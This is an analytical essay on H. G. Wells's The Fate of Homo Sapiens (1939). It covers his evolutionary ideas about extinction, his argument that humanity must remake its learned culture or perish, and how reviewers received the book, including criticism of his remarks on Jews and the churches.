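# H. G. Wells's The Fate of Homo Sapiens (1939): will humanity survive?

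## The book, and Wells's ideas about extinction before 1939

H. G. Wells's *The Fate of Homo Sapiens* (1939) is about whether the human species will survive. Wells, an English novelist and social critic, argued that nature gives humans no more protection than it gave the animals that have died out, and that people would die out too unless they rebuilt their ideas and institutions. The subtitle promises "an unemotional statement" of what is happening to Homo sapiens and of what the species may soon have to face.

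Secker and Warburg published the book in London in 1939. The Wellcome Collection's catalogue doesn't give the month, but *Time*'s reviewer wrote that Wells had finished it the previous summer, before the war, in answer to a challenge to describe the world as he saw it. The American edition was titled *The Fate of Man*. Some bibliographers name the Alliance Book Corporation as its publisher, and others name Longmans, Green. Alliance is the better answer, since *Time* listed the new book under that name alone. Longmans, Green are probably named because they distributed Alliance's books to the trade.

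Wells came to the subject as a biologist. According to Mason Harris's edition of *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (2009), he was born in 1866 to struggling shopkeepers in Bromley, on the edge of London, and escaped a draper's apprenticeship by winning a scholarship to a new government science school in South Kensington. There, at eighteen, he began a year of biology under T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most combative public defender. He did less well later, failing his third-year geology examination and leaving in 1887 without a degree, as McNabb (2015) notes in *The Beast Within*. He taught science until 1893 and then made his living as a writer. *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds* made him famous in the 1890s. After the First World War he became a best-selling popular historian and campaigned for a world state, by which he meant a single political community of all humanity. By 1939 he could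 describe himself as "a fair sample of the more progressive thought of my time", a phrase that a contemporary reviewer quoted in *Homo Sapiens and H. G. Wells*.

### Evolution with no promise of progress

Wells learned from Huxley that natural selection has no built-in direction and produces only adaptation. Individuals vary, and those whose variations suit where they live leave more young, so over many generations the species becomes adapted to its surroundings. An animal that takes up an easy life, such as a parasite inside its host, may become better adapted by losing eyes or limbs. Victorian zoologists called this kind of simplification degeneration, and one of them, E. Ray Lankester, published a short book on it in 1880.

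Wells took up the idea in "Zoological Retrogression", which he wrote for the *Gentleman's Magazine* of September 1891. In McNabb's summary, Wells compared the course of evolution to a man wandering through a city, who takes side turnings, doubles back and sometimes goes by the Underground. Many of his readers thought of it as a steady climb with themselves at the top. Wells did not think degeneration was always a dead end. Hughes and Philmus (1973), in *The Early Science Journalism of H.G. Wells*, a survey of ninety early pieces, record his example of a degenerate mud-fish of the Silurian period that became the ancestor of the land animals, and so of man. Wells called this capacity for being reshaped "plasticity", and thought human beings had enough of it that they probably had a long future of change ahead. But he also thought some humble creature might already be acquiring the equipment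 to replace them, so anyone forecasting the "Coming Man" had to consider a "Coming Beast" too.

Two years later, in "On Extinction", Wells wrote about species that die out. The two-page piece in *Chambers's Journal* has more mood than argument. He called extinction the saddest chapter of biology, ranked it with the tragedies of Sophocles and Shakespeare, and wondered whether the bison sensed that the grasslands had once belonged to its kind. He ended with Thomas Hood's poem "The Last Man", in which a pestilence empties the earth until two men remain, and then one. Hughes and Philmus date the piece to 3 September 1893, while an online bibliography gives 30 September. The later date must be right, because *Chambers's* came out on Saturdays and 3 September was a Sunday that year.

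Wells first made the argument in "The Extinction of Man", which the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper, published on 25 September 1894, by Hughes and Philmus's dating. He reprinted it with a slight addition in his collection *Certain Personal Matters* (1897). The essay begins with the fossil record. The great reptiles of the Mesozoic seemed as secure in their day as humanity does now, and so did the sabre-toothed cats and other large mammals of South America. All of them vanished, some near the height of their power. Wells then generalises, in italics, that the fossils never show a really dominant species succeeded by its own descendants. Usually a rare and unimportant kind of animal takes its place, and the dominant species disappears along with most of its near relations. Sometimes no rival appears, and the dominant species dies out from disease, famine or what he called the "cumulative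 inefficiency that comes of a too undisputed life".

The generalisation is less certain than the italics suggest. Zoologists now class birds as living descendants of dinosaurs, a relationship Huxley himself had argued for in the 1860s, so at least one ruling group did leave descendants. Wells's more modest point still holds. Dominance has never exempted a species from extinction, and anyone who thinks humanity is an exception needs to give a reason.

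Wells next considers, with evident enjoyment, what might replace humans. He says that human mastery stops at the low-water mark and that nobody controls life in the sea. Tropical crabs already live on land, and he cites an extinct relative, *Paradoxides*, to show that such creatures could reach six feet. (*Paradoxides* was actually a trilobite and stayed well under two feet.) Octopuses might acquire a taste for shipwrecked sailors and, in a few score years, come up the beaches after holidaymakers. By then, a "Professor Gargoyle" would have classified the first specimen as a large variety of a known species. The migratory ants of Central Africa already force whole villages to flee, and European settlers might remove the check that keeps them in Africa by killing off the animals that eat them. Finally, bacteria are adapting too, and a new plague might kill "the entire hundred" per cent where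 earlier ones had killed ten or thirty.

Wells uses the four to loosen the reader's sense of what is normal, not to forecast. He calls the octopus a possibility, "if perhaps a remote one". A world overrun by ants looks incredible, he argues, only because nobody has seen one, and a world overrun by small, feeble apes would have looked just as incredible to a mammoth. He overstates his case at the close, where he says that for every earlier ruling animal the hour of complete ascendancy was the eve of its overthrow. The big reptiles held their position for well over a hundred million years. The fossil record is evidence that survival is not guaranteed, but it does not show when humans might die out.

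Unlike rivals and plagues, the "too undisputed life" is a danger from within, and Wells devoted a book to it. In *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller goes forward some 800,000 years and finds that people who had completely mastered nature have become the Eloi, pretty and childlike, whom the underground Morlocks keep for food. With nothing left to strive against, the Eloi had dwindled in body and mind. Jay, in *Man of the Year Million*, reads the novels of these years as "a sustained polemic on a single theme", the social consequences of evolutionary biology. On that reading, Wells was making the same case in his fiction and his journalism, and up to 1895 it was a dark one, in which human beings had little or no control over their future.

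### Stone Age nature and learned civilisation

Wells came to a more hopeful view because of a discouraging theory of heredity. Many Victorians followed the French naturalist Lamarck in believing that parents pass on what they acquire in life, so that a well-taught generation would have children with slightly better natural abilities. The German biologist August Weismann held instead that the hereditary material in the sex cells, which he named the germ plasm, is sealed off from the rest of the body, so nothing a person learns or suffers can affect it. If Weismann was right, a child inherits the same things however its parents lived.

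Wells criticised Weismann in print in December 1894 but accepted his view within weeks or months. McNabb finds the change in an article of January 1895, while Hughes and Philmus place it by early March. The new view depressed Wells at first. In a review called "Bio-Optimism", in August 1895, he wrote that natural selection "grips us more grimly than it ever did", because he now thought education could not reverse a decline in the human stock. He then noticed that education might improve people without changing the stock at all.

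Wells set this out in "Human Evolution, an Artificial Process", which the *Fortnightly Review* published in October 1896 and much of which Harris reprints. The essay argues that inherited human nature has hardly changed since the later Palaeolithic, the age of chipped stone tools, and that almost everything separating a civilised person from a Stone Age hunter is learned.

Wells supported the first proposition with arithmetic. He argued that natural selection changes a species by killing some of each generation before they breed, so the speed of change depends on how quickly generations follow one another and how many young each produces and loses. He had made the general point in a short article of December 1894, concluding that the future belonged to "small, fecund, and precocious creatures". Now he compared human beings with rabbits. He assumed four human generations to a century, which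 he thought generous, and ten thousand years since people began to polish their stone tools, which gives four hundred generations. Wells concluded that humanity could have changed in that time only as much as the rabbit "could get through in a century".

The number of generations does not quite account for that result. A rabbit can breed at about six months, so a century holds some two hundred rabbit generations, and four hundred human generations would match two rabbit centuries. The other half of his reasoning has to explain the rest of the gap. Rabbits bear many young and most die early, so selection is far stronger in each generation than it is among people, who have few children and raise a large share of them.

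Wells added two more arguments. The first was that civilisation shelters nearly everyone born into it, weak and strong alike, so selection has mostly stopped acting on human beings. As many people are born above the average in any quality as below it, and the average stays the same. The second was that decent citizens spend much of their effort suppressing rage, sexual desire and the love of hunting, and forcing themselves through monotonous work. Selection under civilised conditions could not have produced impulses so damaging to civilised life, but they would suit a savage. Wells inferred that people still have the savage's impulses.

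Wells overstated his case about the body. Geneticists have since found that the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among herding peoples well within his ten thousand years, under strong selection. A single gene that greatly benefits its carriers can spread quickly even in a slow-breeding animal. Temper and intelligence depend on a great many genes, and his broad claim remains plausible for them, though his arithmetic alone could not establish it.

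Wells claimed less for the second proposition, calling it an opinion that could not be fully proved. He pointed to "wolf-boys", children who had grown up without human company and had neither speech nor manners. He also imagined a newborn of his own day carried back to a Palaeolithic mother, and thought it would grow up a savage no better than the others. The wolf-boys are weak evidence, because they show that upbringing is necessary but not that heredity contributes nothing to the difference between modern and Palaeolithic people. His account of how that difference could have arisen is stronger. Speech made tradition possible, along with larger joint undertakings and more complex trades. Writing came some thousands of years later. It let knowledge accumulate and may have let small, personally ruled communities merge into larger states. To an evolutionist, all this happened in an instant,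 like a country flooding after a dam has slowly weakened.

Wells divided the civilised person into two parts. He called the inherited part the natural man, "the culminating ape", and thought it more resistant to change than any other living creature. He called the acquired part the artificial man, which is made of tradition, example and reasoned thought and changes easily. He described morality as the padding that lets a round savage sit in the square hole of the state, and sin as the conflict between the two parts.

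Much of this comes from Huxley. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", Huxley had said that the qualities which carried humanity through the struggle for existence, those of "the ape and tiger", become defects in a settled society, and that moral progress means resisting the process that made us. He expected these qualities to persist and warned that the earth's upward course must one day reverse, but he allowed that intelligence and will, in common effort, might improve the conditions of life for longer than all recorded history. Wells accepted the conflict but put more emphasis on the remedy. He reasoned that if the acquired part of a person makes civilisation possible, and people shape it on purpose through teaching, books and the stage, then education becomes the deliberate manufacture of civilised human beings. He thought humanity was already steering itself in "a rude and undisciplined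 way", and did not need generations of suffering under selection, or what he called the "Systematic Massacre of the Unfit", to improve.

F. H. Perry Coste, an occasional writer on science, attacked the essay in the journal *Natural Science* in March 1897 and thought his objections fatal. Wells conceded a change of wording but kept his conclusion. By then he had also published a sequel, "Morals and Civilization", which brings out a danger in his theory. If everyone's learned ideas and habits disappeared in a single night, the railways, factories and guns would still be there in the morning, but the people among them would be barbarians in nightclothes, looking for weapons. On this view, civilisation exists only in people's heads, and each generation has to learn it again. In January 1895 Wells had used the phrase "mental superstructure" for the part of an animal's mind that might be recast.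 In 1939 he used it for the whole learned layer of knowledge, ideas and habits on top of inherited human nature.

### From "The Discovery of the Future" to *The Outline of History*

In January 1902 Wells gave a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, "The Discovery of the Future". His main claim was that people could learn to predict the future the way geologists had reconstructed a past no one witnessed, by reasoning from general causes. He thought this could work at least for the large movements of societies, if not for individuals. He then listed ways humanity might end. Some mass of matter from space might wreck the solar system. A new disease might kill everyone, a possibility he described in nearly the same words he had used in 1894. Vapours from inside the earth or poison from a comet's tail might foul the air, new animals might prey on people, or some drug or madness might ruin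 their minds. Even if none of that happened, the sun would cool and the earth would freeze. Wells found this last ending the most convincing, and the physics of the day made it look certain.

He then told his audience that he did not believe it, because he had come to believe in a purpose in the world and in "the greatness of human destiny". This was a statement of faith, and nothing in his catalogue of disasters supports it. He also appealed to evolution. Life had evolved from the slime between the tides to the human mind, and he saw no reason to suppose that the ascent had finished. He ended by picturing descendants who would stand on the earth as on a footstool and reach out among the stars. In his essays of the early 1890s, he had treated the idea that man is not the last word in evolution as a threat, but here he treated it as a promise. For that promise to be fulfilled, a dominant species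 would have to be succeeded by its own descendants, which Wells had said in 1894 the fossils never show. His 1896 essay partly explains why he thought humanity might be the exception, since no earlier dominant species could change its way of life by teaching its young something new.

In *HG Wells and the human animal*, Gray takes up a 1909 letter in which D. H. Lawrence called Wells "a terrible pessimist". Gray argues that Wells never really believed in humanity's future and always suspected that humans, being incurably irrational, would destroy themselves. The early fiction supports this reading well. The essays fit it less well, because in them Wells treats human irrationality as fixed but places his hope in what people can learn, though he could have held that view and still feared at times for humanity's future.

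Wells wrote *The Outline of History*, published as a book in 1920, to supply some of the learning himself. He told the story of life from its beginnings through all of human history as a single narrative, hoping that people who shared a past might come to accept a shared government. The Palaeolithic savage still appears in the *Outline*, where McNabb points out that one plate shows the red-haired, copper-skinned figure Wells had described in an 1894 book review. Near the end is the work's best-remembered sentence, that human history "becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe". By education Wells meant what he had meant in 1896, the making of the artificial man. The First World War had added the idea of a race. In the 1890s Wells had set no deadline for education, because the dangers he feared were remote or slow. By 1920 humans, still biologically Stone Age animals, had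 aircraft and poison gas, and Wells thought education had to succeed before the next war.

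## Why Wells thought humanity would die out unless it changed

By 1939 Wells no longer thought that education was winning its race with catastrophe. He made his case in pieces across *The Fate of Homo Sapiens*, and it comes to five claims:

1. Nature does not favour human beings over any other animal.
2. Human invention has changed the conditions of life faster than they changed at any earlier time in human history.
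3. Bodily inheritance cannot keep up, so people must adapt through what they learn, their mental superstructure.
4. The mental superstructure is failing to adapt.
5. Unless people remake it, the species will go down through degradation and suffering to death.

### The evidence Wells offered

Wells made the point about nature most bluntly near the end of the book, in a passage that the reviewer R. A. L. Smith quoted in *Homo Sapiens and H. G. Wells*. He wrote that nature is no more biased towards human beings than it was towards ichthyosaurs or pterodactyls. Ichthyosaurs, which were sea reptiles, and pterodactyls, which were flying reptiles, both thrived for an immense time before dying out. Wells was attacking the argument that because evolution moves upward and man is the most intelligent animal, man will either rule the earth for good or give rise to something better. The American anthropologist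 Loren Eiseley (1950) later set out this argument in order to criticise it. Its weak point is the premise that evolution moves upward. If evolution produces only adaptation, nobody can predict the next advance from the earlier ones. In The Public Domain Review's *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress*, the historian Peter Bowler traces this point to Lankester. A large brain was useful in the conditions in which it evolved, but it may not be useful in others.

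Wells drew mostly on his own memory to show how fast the world was changing. *The Fate of Homo Sapiens* (Wells, 1939) compares the world he knew as a young man in 1888 with the world fifty years later. In 1888 he and his fellow students doubted that flying machines or electric traction would ever work. They knew submarines from Jules Verne's fiction, and radio was a laboratory experiment. By 1939, he argued, aircraft and radio had abolished distance, and in a single generation humanity had gone from general scarcity to the possibility of plenty for everyone. He concluded that merging the world into one state, an absurd dream in 1888, had become an urgent necessity.

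Wells had argued in 1896 that inherited human nature had barely changed in four hundred generations, so fifty years, or about two generations, could do nothing to fit people for aircraft and radio. People would have to learn to live with these inventions, which meant changing what *The Fate of Man* calls the world's "mental superstructure, its knowledge, idea and habit system". Wells wanted historians to study the past in the same way, as the relation of a species to its changing surroundings, which he called human ecology. *The Outlook for Homo Sapiens*, which later combined the book with its sequel, has chapters titled "How Species Survive" and "History Becomes Ecology".

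Human beings, unlike ichthyosaurs, could also see changes coming, which gave them a chance to change their habits before their surroundings killed them. "We live in a planning world", Wells wrote, in a passage quoted in *H. G. Wells, British Patriot in Search of a World State* (1950), and he thought people's attention was turning more and more from today to tomorrow.

Wells's evidence that people were wasting the chance came largely from schools. When he was fourteen, some twenty years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, his teachers were still teaching the Creation and the Flood, and most of the books he could get were ten to twenty years old. Wells thought the universities of 1939 were not much better, because their cleverest students went on to advanced history, philosophy and economics knowing no biology. Meanwhile, governments were taking over radio and cinema, which he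 had hoped would educate the world, and using them for propaganda. Even the scientists disagreed about what to do. The British Association, the country's main public body for science, had set up a division to study science and society. Wells went to some of its debates and found that some members wanted scientists to become a force in public opinion, while others were content for them to remain subordinate.

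This is good evidence that ideas lag behind events, but much weaker evidence that the lag will prove fatal. Wells's own life even counts a little against his view, since four years of study between 1880 and 1888 replaced nearly everything he had believed about the world. Wells would have agreed that if one badly taught shop-boy could change that much, a generation with better schools might too, but he would have asked who was going to build the schools.

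### War as an example

War is the clearest case of a habit that people kept after conditions had changed. According to *Time*'s reviewer, Wells held that war had once been a way of removing "the young male surplus", and that technology had turned it into an enormous waste. The biological reasoning is presumably that a community can lose many of its young men and still raise as many children, because the remaining men can father them. A tribe that fought its neighbours every few years might withstand its losses, and might gain land.

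Nothing in nature guarantees that humanity can keep surviving its habit of war. Inventors have since made it possible to fight the same quarrels with bombers and poison gas, which kill women and children along with the young men and destroy the towns that feed the survivors. The tempers that make men willing to fight have not changed, and on Wells's account of heredity they will not change for thousands of years. People can change only what they have learned, such as which flag to die for and whether to have separate armies at all. They had tried once, with the League of Nations, but in a passage Smith quoted, Wells called it "an extremely naive attempt to stop the current of history" because it kept the separate nations and their frontiers. With those still in place, wars would go on, each with better weapons than the last, until humanity could no longer survive them.

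Wells oversimplifies earlier warfare. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), hunger and disease followed the armies across Germany and killed perhaps a fifth of the population or more, most of whom never fought. Some countries also had no surplus of young men. The 1911 census found over a million more women than men in England and Wales, three years before the First World War began. But Wells's example still holds as long as war became much more harmful while people stayed as ready to fight, and the harm done by war did increase greatly between 1618 and 1939.

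Wells wrote that Nazi Germany "may well bring down conclusive disaster on our species". In *Time*, the reason given is the wastefulness of modern war. The book's introduction suggests another. Wells complained there that the Nazi government had brought psychology, mathematical physics and ethnology under official control, though none of them had anything to do with armaments. On his argument, the regime was dangerous both because it was preparing a war with the most destructive weapons yet made and because it was suppressing the kind of learning that might have led people to give up war. Aircraft and radio had connected the continents, so a disaster that began in Germany could spread. This is a strong case that Nazi Germany threatened civilisation, but a much weaker one that it threatened the whole species.

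### Extinction or collapse?

Most of Wells's evidence concerns the collapse of civilisation, not human extinction. When a civilisation collapses, its states, trades and schools break down, and the survivors live on in poorer and more scattered groups. Bombed cities, censored science and bad schools can all occur while plenty of people remain alive. But Wells compares humanity to animals that became extinct, such as the pterodactyl.

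Wells did mean extinction, and he thought collapse would lead to it. He wrote of the salvation "of our species", and in the passage near the end he put degradation and suffering first and death last. But he knew that civilization could collapse without humanity dying out. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a war with atomic bombs brings down the social order, and the survivors set up a world government.

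Wells's theory of human nature makes the last stage of his argument, that humanity would die out, harder to defend. If people are still Stone Age animals under a layer of learning, then losing the learning should leave them with bodies and instincts suited to Stone Age life, which their ancestors lived for hundreds of thousands of years. Wells might have answered that people could no longer return to that life. In 1939 the world held about 2.3 billion people, far more than hunting and gathering could feed, and very few of them knew how to hunt or gather. Most would starve, and the rest would be left with a stripped countryside and the guns that remained. But there would still be survivors on several continents, and something else, such as a new disease, would have to kill every one of them. The war that Wells feared killed about three per cent of the people then alive, and by 1950 the world's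 population was larger than it had been in 1939.

Fossils cannot supply the missing step or justify Wells's urgency. A mammal species commonly lasts about a million years, which implies about a one in ten thousand chance of dying out in any given century. Anyone who thinks the risk to humans in the twentieth century was much higher must base that on Wells's claims about invention and the failure to adapt to it. Fossils offer no precedent for or against those claims, because no extinct animal ever had to cope with machines of its own making. The last pterodactyls, for example, almost certainly died in the aftermath of an asteroid strike.

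### Warning or prediction?

Wells also seems to give two different answers about whether people can still save themselves. The more hopeful one is in a passage that Legend Books used to describe its 2022 reprint. Wells compares the religions and the patriotic and moral systems of his day to the buildings of a great city caught in a landslide. As the walls bulge and the rafters fall, people cling to the houses in which they were born. At most they "scuttle into the house opposite", meaning that they convert to a rival creed, which is no safer because the ground is moving under both houses. They accuse one another of secret mining, and whenever the noise stops, they announce that the landslide is over. By the time they understand, most are too frantic to think of the "one supreme engineering effort" that might cut off the water loosening the hillside. Wells says such a rescue is "still possible"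 if people put all their energy into uniting mankind, but that even the most hopeful mind can say no more than that.

Near the end of the book, on pages 311 and 312 of the 329-page London edition, Wells describes humanity's fate without attaching any condition. He says that in spite of his taste for "brave-looking optimism" he now perceives that the universe is bored with man, and he describes man as drifting down "the stream of fate", ever faster and with ever less intelligence. Smith took this as a melancholy prediction. John F. Fagan, in another contemporary review, *Wishing Wells*, came away with the opposite impression. He thought Wells's man "could be the master of his fate" if he were less of a fool, and that human stupidity annoyed Wells, not human helplessness.

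Fagan's reading fits the argument better. The book is a conditional warning by someone who had come to doubt that people would listen. The warning and the doubt are compatible, just as a doctor can tell a heavy drinker that drink will kill him unless he stops, and also expect that he won't stop. In the bleak passage Wells stated only his expectation, but elsewhere in the book he was still looking for a way out. "I do not know how to accelerate matters", he wrote, in a line that *Time* printed, and he would have had no reason to write that if he had thought the outcome was settled.

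### Can biology explain a society?

Fagan agreed with a good deal of the book but thought its method was a mistake. He argued that nobody can apply a biological technique to groups of people, any more than anyone can weigh the beauty of the *Moonlight Sonata*. "How would Mr. Wells dissect a class?" he asked. In his view, Wells had renamed ordinary history "ecology" and learned nothing by doing so. Fagan thought that, without the jargon, Wells was only saying that life is a struggle with circumstances and that people who look after their own interests do better, which he considered common sense that did not need Darwin to support it.

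The jibe about dissection is easy to answer, since plenty of biologists never dissect anything. An ecologist who wants to know why the hares in a forest become scarce every ten years or so counts the hares and their predators. Wells had already tried to study human groups in this spirit in *The Science of Life*, the large popular biology he wrote with his son G. P. Wells and the zoologist Julian Huxley. The book looked at religion and education "strictly as a biological force", asking what each does for the survival of the species. It also described creeds, churches, states and classes as organisations larger than the individual, into which individual minds tend to merge. The merging of minds is speculative, but even a sceptic can accept that biologists can study how a class or a church changes the way its members live and how many children they raise.

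Fagan's complaint about mere words is harder to answer. Biologists judge how well a population is adapted largely by whether its members survive and breed, and by that test humanity was doing well, having grown from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 2.3 billion in 1939. When Wells called man ill-adapted, he was thinking of war, fear and wasted lives, which are good reasons for concern but not what zoologists measure. He needs the further claim that the growth could not last. Biology does offer examples of growing populations that collapsed. In 1911 the American government put twenty-five reindeer on St Paul, an island off Alaska. By 1938 there were about two thousand, but they had been eating the winter lichen faster than it grew, and in 1950 there were eight. Whether humanity in 1939 was in a similar position depended on food, weapons and governments, so Wells had to argue the point from history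 rather than biology.

### Does the argument put purpose back into nature?

Wells said that nature had no preferences, yet he also described a process that moves in a definite direction and told human beings to conform to it or perish. In *Religious Orientations of H. G. Wells*, a 1972 article in the *Harvard Theological Review*, Willis B. Glover objected that this "clearly implies a cosmic teleology", whether or not Wells would have liked the word. Teleology means explaining things by the purpose they serve, as when someone says that rain falls so that crops can grow. If Glover is right, Wells rejected Providence but kept the same idea under another name.

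However, a species can have to conform or perish without any purpose behind it. When a pond dries up in summer, fish that can neither breathe air nor reach other water die, though nothing intended their deaths. Wells could say that people supplied the direction of change themselves. Engineers wanted faster aircraft and armies wanted longer-ranged guns, and together they brought distant places within easier reach of each other without anyone planning that result. The "must" in his argument then means only that people have to change if they want to live.

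Wells's language does give Glover some support. He describes the universe as if it had moods, saying that it is bored with man and turns "a hard face to him". He also wrote that "the stars in their courses" were fighting against national frontiers, a phrase from the Book of Judges, where the stars fight on the side of Israel. Many palaeontologists of his time believed that evolution had a built-in course. In *Decadent Dinosaurs*, Fallon (2023) discusses two versions of this idea: that a line of animals evolves along a fixed track, and that a whole group grows old and dies as an individual does. He finds that Wells and other writers used such ideas in fiction. A reader who knew that fiction could easily take "the stream of fate" to mean that the human species had reached old age.

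The five claims don't depend on any of this, and the passages about the stars and boredom only add colour. Wells's certainty that only one adaptation would work is harder to remove. If adaptation can take as many turns as the wandering man in his 1891 essay, people might find several ways of living with their inventions, including treaties between states that stayed separate. Wells had to show why each of these would fail before he could say that survival required a single world community.

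## What stood in the way, and what Wells proposed

Wells went through the religions and political systems of 1939 one at a time to try to show that half-measures would fail. He called these critical sketches "cultural summaries" and said readers would find them "much easier to run away from than to disprove". He asked whether each system helped people change their ideas as fast as their surroundings were changing, and nearly always concluded that it didn't. Smith, who reviewed the book in *Blackfriars*, the English Dominicans' monthly, thought Wells's judgements were shallow because he measured every creed against biology and made little effort to see it as its followers did.

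### The chapter on the Jews

Wells saw the Jews as an obstacle because he thought they insisted on remaining a separate people. He wanted humanity to merge into one community, and he thought belief in a Chosen People was a barrier to that. By this reasoning, Zionism, the movement for a Jewish national home in Palestine, would add one more nation to a world that already had too many. According to Smith, Wells told the Jews that their only hope of survival was to give up the belief that they were chosen and join in "that enormous effort to reconstruct human mentality". Smith thought Wells dealt very inadequately with the history and aims of Zionism.

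The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Wells Warns Jews Their Troubles Will Mount Unless They Assimilate*, a news report from the day of publication, quotes a harsher passage. Wells asked, "Why should any country want these inassimilable aliens, bent on preserving their distinctiveness?" He wrote that "their troubles are bound to intensify" until Jews assimilated and abandoned the chosen-people idea.

Governments were facing that question, and lives depended on the answer. In July 1938 delegates from thirty-two countries had met at Évian, France, to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria, and nearly all of them had declined to take many more. Wells's advice was also useless to the people in most danger. German Jews were already among the most assimilated in Europe. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 classed a person with three Jewish grandparents as a Jew, whatever that person believed, so a man whose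 parents had become Lutherans before he was born could still lose his citizenship.

Several later writers have accused Wells of antisemitism. George Orwell, in a 1945 essay on antisemitism in Britain, listed him among the English authors who had written passages that readers would by then condemn as antisemitic. Michael Coren made the accusation at length in a hostile 1993 biography. The literary scholar Bryan Cheyette, writing in the same year, considered him more ambivalent.

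The best defence of Wells is that he asked everybody to give up their separateness, including Catholics and British patriots, and that he rejected theories of racial superiority. The historian Edward Mead Earle, in *H. G. Wells, British Patriot in Search of a World State*, praised a chapter of *A Modern Utopia* (1905) as a very effective answer to such theories. This clears Wells of the Nazi kind of antisemitism, which held that Jews could never change, but not of blaming people for their own persecution. In *The Anatomy of Frustration* (1936), which Earle quotes, he had gone further and called National Socialism "essentially Jewish in spirit and origin", arguing that Germans had learned national conceit from the Old Testament. But Nazi racial theory came far more from nineteenth-century writers on race, and some of Hitler's supporters in the Protestant churches wanted to discard the Old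 Testament.

### The churches

Wells called the Catholic Church "the most formidable single antagonist in the way of human readjustment". In *Wishing Wells*, a second review in *Blackfriars*, John F. Fagan explained that Wells made this charge because he regarded Christianity as an emotional distraction from the work of putting the world right. Wells was ruder in a line that *Time* printed, asking why intelligent people accepted "this strange heap of mental corruption".

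Both Catholic reviewers thought Wells knew little about the history of the Church. Wells had written that Christianity adopted the Trinity in the second century, "very manifestly from Alexandria", and that it turned the Egyptian goddess Isis and her infant Horus into the Virgin and Child. Smith answered the first claim by citing a standard work by the French scholar Jules Lebreton. He complained that Wells gave no date or circumstances for the second, and that the only authority Wells cited on church history was Joseph McCabe, a former friar who campaigned against religion.

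Smith is mostly right. The Gospel of Matthew, which most scholars date to the first century, already names Father, Son and Holy Spirit together, and the earliest surviving Christian use of a word for the Trinity is by a bishop of Antioch. But Christians did not settle the doctrine until the fourth century, and Alexandrians did a lot of the arguing. Egyptian artists may well have modelled some pictures of Mary nursing her child on Isis, but borrowing a pose would not show that Christians also borrowed a belief.

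None of this shows whether the Church was holding people back in 1939. To judge that, Wells needed to look at what Catholics taught and did in his own time, and Fagan thought Wells had never heard of Christian social ethics. Popes had been writing about wages and the duties of employers since 1891. Fagan also tried to use Wells's biology against him. He argued that if religion, art and love have evolved, they must have evolved for some useful purpose, so a scientific thinker cannot dismiss them. Wells could answer from his account of human nature that a habit that helped a Stone Age band may harm a crowded world with bombers. But he would still have to show that religion had become harmful, and he could not do that by pointing to its age.

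Wells knew Protestantism from childhood. In the introduction, he recalls a God who seemed to spy on him, usually with disapproval, and a faith full of slaughtered lambs and cruel judgement. He went on fearing this God for some time after he stopped believing. In 1936 he had blamed Lutheran schools for poisoning the German mind by treating the Bible as beyond criticism. Yet he admitted in 1939 that his own thinking probably owed more than he realised to the "liberal, protestant, progressive world" of fifty years earlier.

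Religious writers discussed the book at length. Jacks (1940), in *Mr Wells on the Fate of Homo Sapiens*, gave it thirteen pages in the *Hibbert Journal*, a quarterly of religion and philosophy. In the *Baptist Quarterly*, Griffith (1940), in *Mr. H. G. Wells as Gospeller*, pointed out that Wells had once described moments of communion with "something great that is not myself" as the crown of his religious life. Wells later dropped such language but still wanted to serve something larger than himself, and for most of his career he proposed serving the human species.

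### Dictators, oligarchs and Marxists

Wells thought Nazism appealed to frightened people who wanted someone else to do their thinking. In *World Brain*, Wells (1938) had written that people panic when they notice that everything around them is changing and nobody is in control. They turn on one another and then hail a leader who seems to know what to do. For a long time they refuse to see that nothing has improved and that the changes are still coming. A dictatorship therefore blocks adaptation by giving people a reason to stop thinking. Wells saw "hardly a pin to choose" between dictators of the right and the left. His account helps explain why people want a dictator, but not why the Germans wanted Hitler when other frightened nations kept their parliaments.

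Britain had kept its parliament, but Wells thought little of the people who ran the country. In a chapter on "The British Oligarchy" he described a ruling class that saw "Bolshies" as the enemies of God and man, and royalty as "beloved mascots whose very pet dogs are adorable". Such people were unlikely to prepare the country for a new world because they were comfortable in the old one. He thought no better of the Labour Party, writing that it "acknowledges the class inferiority of the workers" and merely bargains to make that inferiority more tolerable.

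Smith thought this estimate old-fashioned and unfair to the civil service, whose honesty Wells never mentioned. He also had a good counterexample to Wells's claim that the will of the common people had never mattered "a rap" in British history. In December 1935 the foreign secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, agreed to a plan that would have given Mussolini much of Abyssinia, and a public outcry forced him to resign. Wells could have replied that Mussolini took the whole country five months later.

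He also exaggerated when he wrote that the British Empire was further from democracy in 1939 than it had been thirty years before. In 1909 no woman could vote for the British Parliament, and neither could a large minority of men. By 1939 nearly all adults could, and about thirty million Indians could vote for provincial assemblies. But Wells meant more by democracy than voting. He thought it was a sham without good schools and some public control of the economy, and Smith agreed. Fagan also approved of Wells's remark that democracy has no "inherent magic successfulness".

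Communists claimed to be doing just what Wells asked, rebuilding society on a scientific theory. He replied that they had stopped being scientific. He called Marx "lazy-minded", and *Time* quoted him as saying that Marxist dogmatism had wrapped itself "like a blanket of fog" round the minds of two generations. He also wrote of "a giant with the head of a newt", which *Time* took to mean Russia and Smith took to mean the Communist Party.

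The two *Blackfriars* reviewers disagreed about this chapter. Fagan thought Wells had identified the basic weakness of Marxism. Smith thought it one of the poorest chapters in the book, because Wells never discussed Marx's theory of history or of class war, which his training equipped him to analyse. Smith's complaint is more serious. Marx held that people's ideas depend largely on how they earn their living and on who owns the land and factories. If Marx was right, Wells could not rebuild the world's ideas first and expect its institutions to follow, as his remedy required.

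### A world state, and someone to run it

Wells had hoped for a league of nations in 1918 and wrote most of a pamphlet in favour of one. He visited Geneva, the League's seat, several times in the 1920s and, according to Earle, came home disliking the League's officials and hangers-on. He later concluded that the League only preserved national frontiers, a verdict Smith called partisan but "not too easy to refute".

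Wells wanted to replace it with what Fagan quotes him as calling a single, progressive and creative world community. This community would end the separate armies and organise production so that everyone shared in the plenty that Wells thought inventions had made possible. He wanted democracy to begin with the economy and to prevent owners from abusing their advantages.

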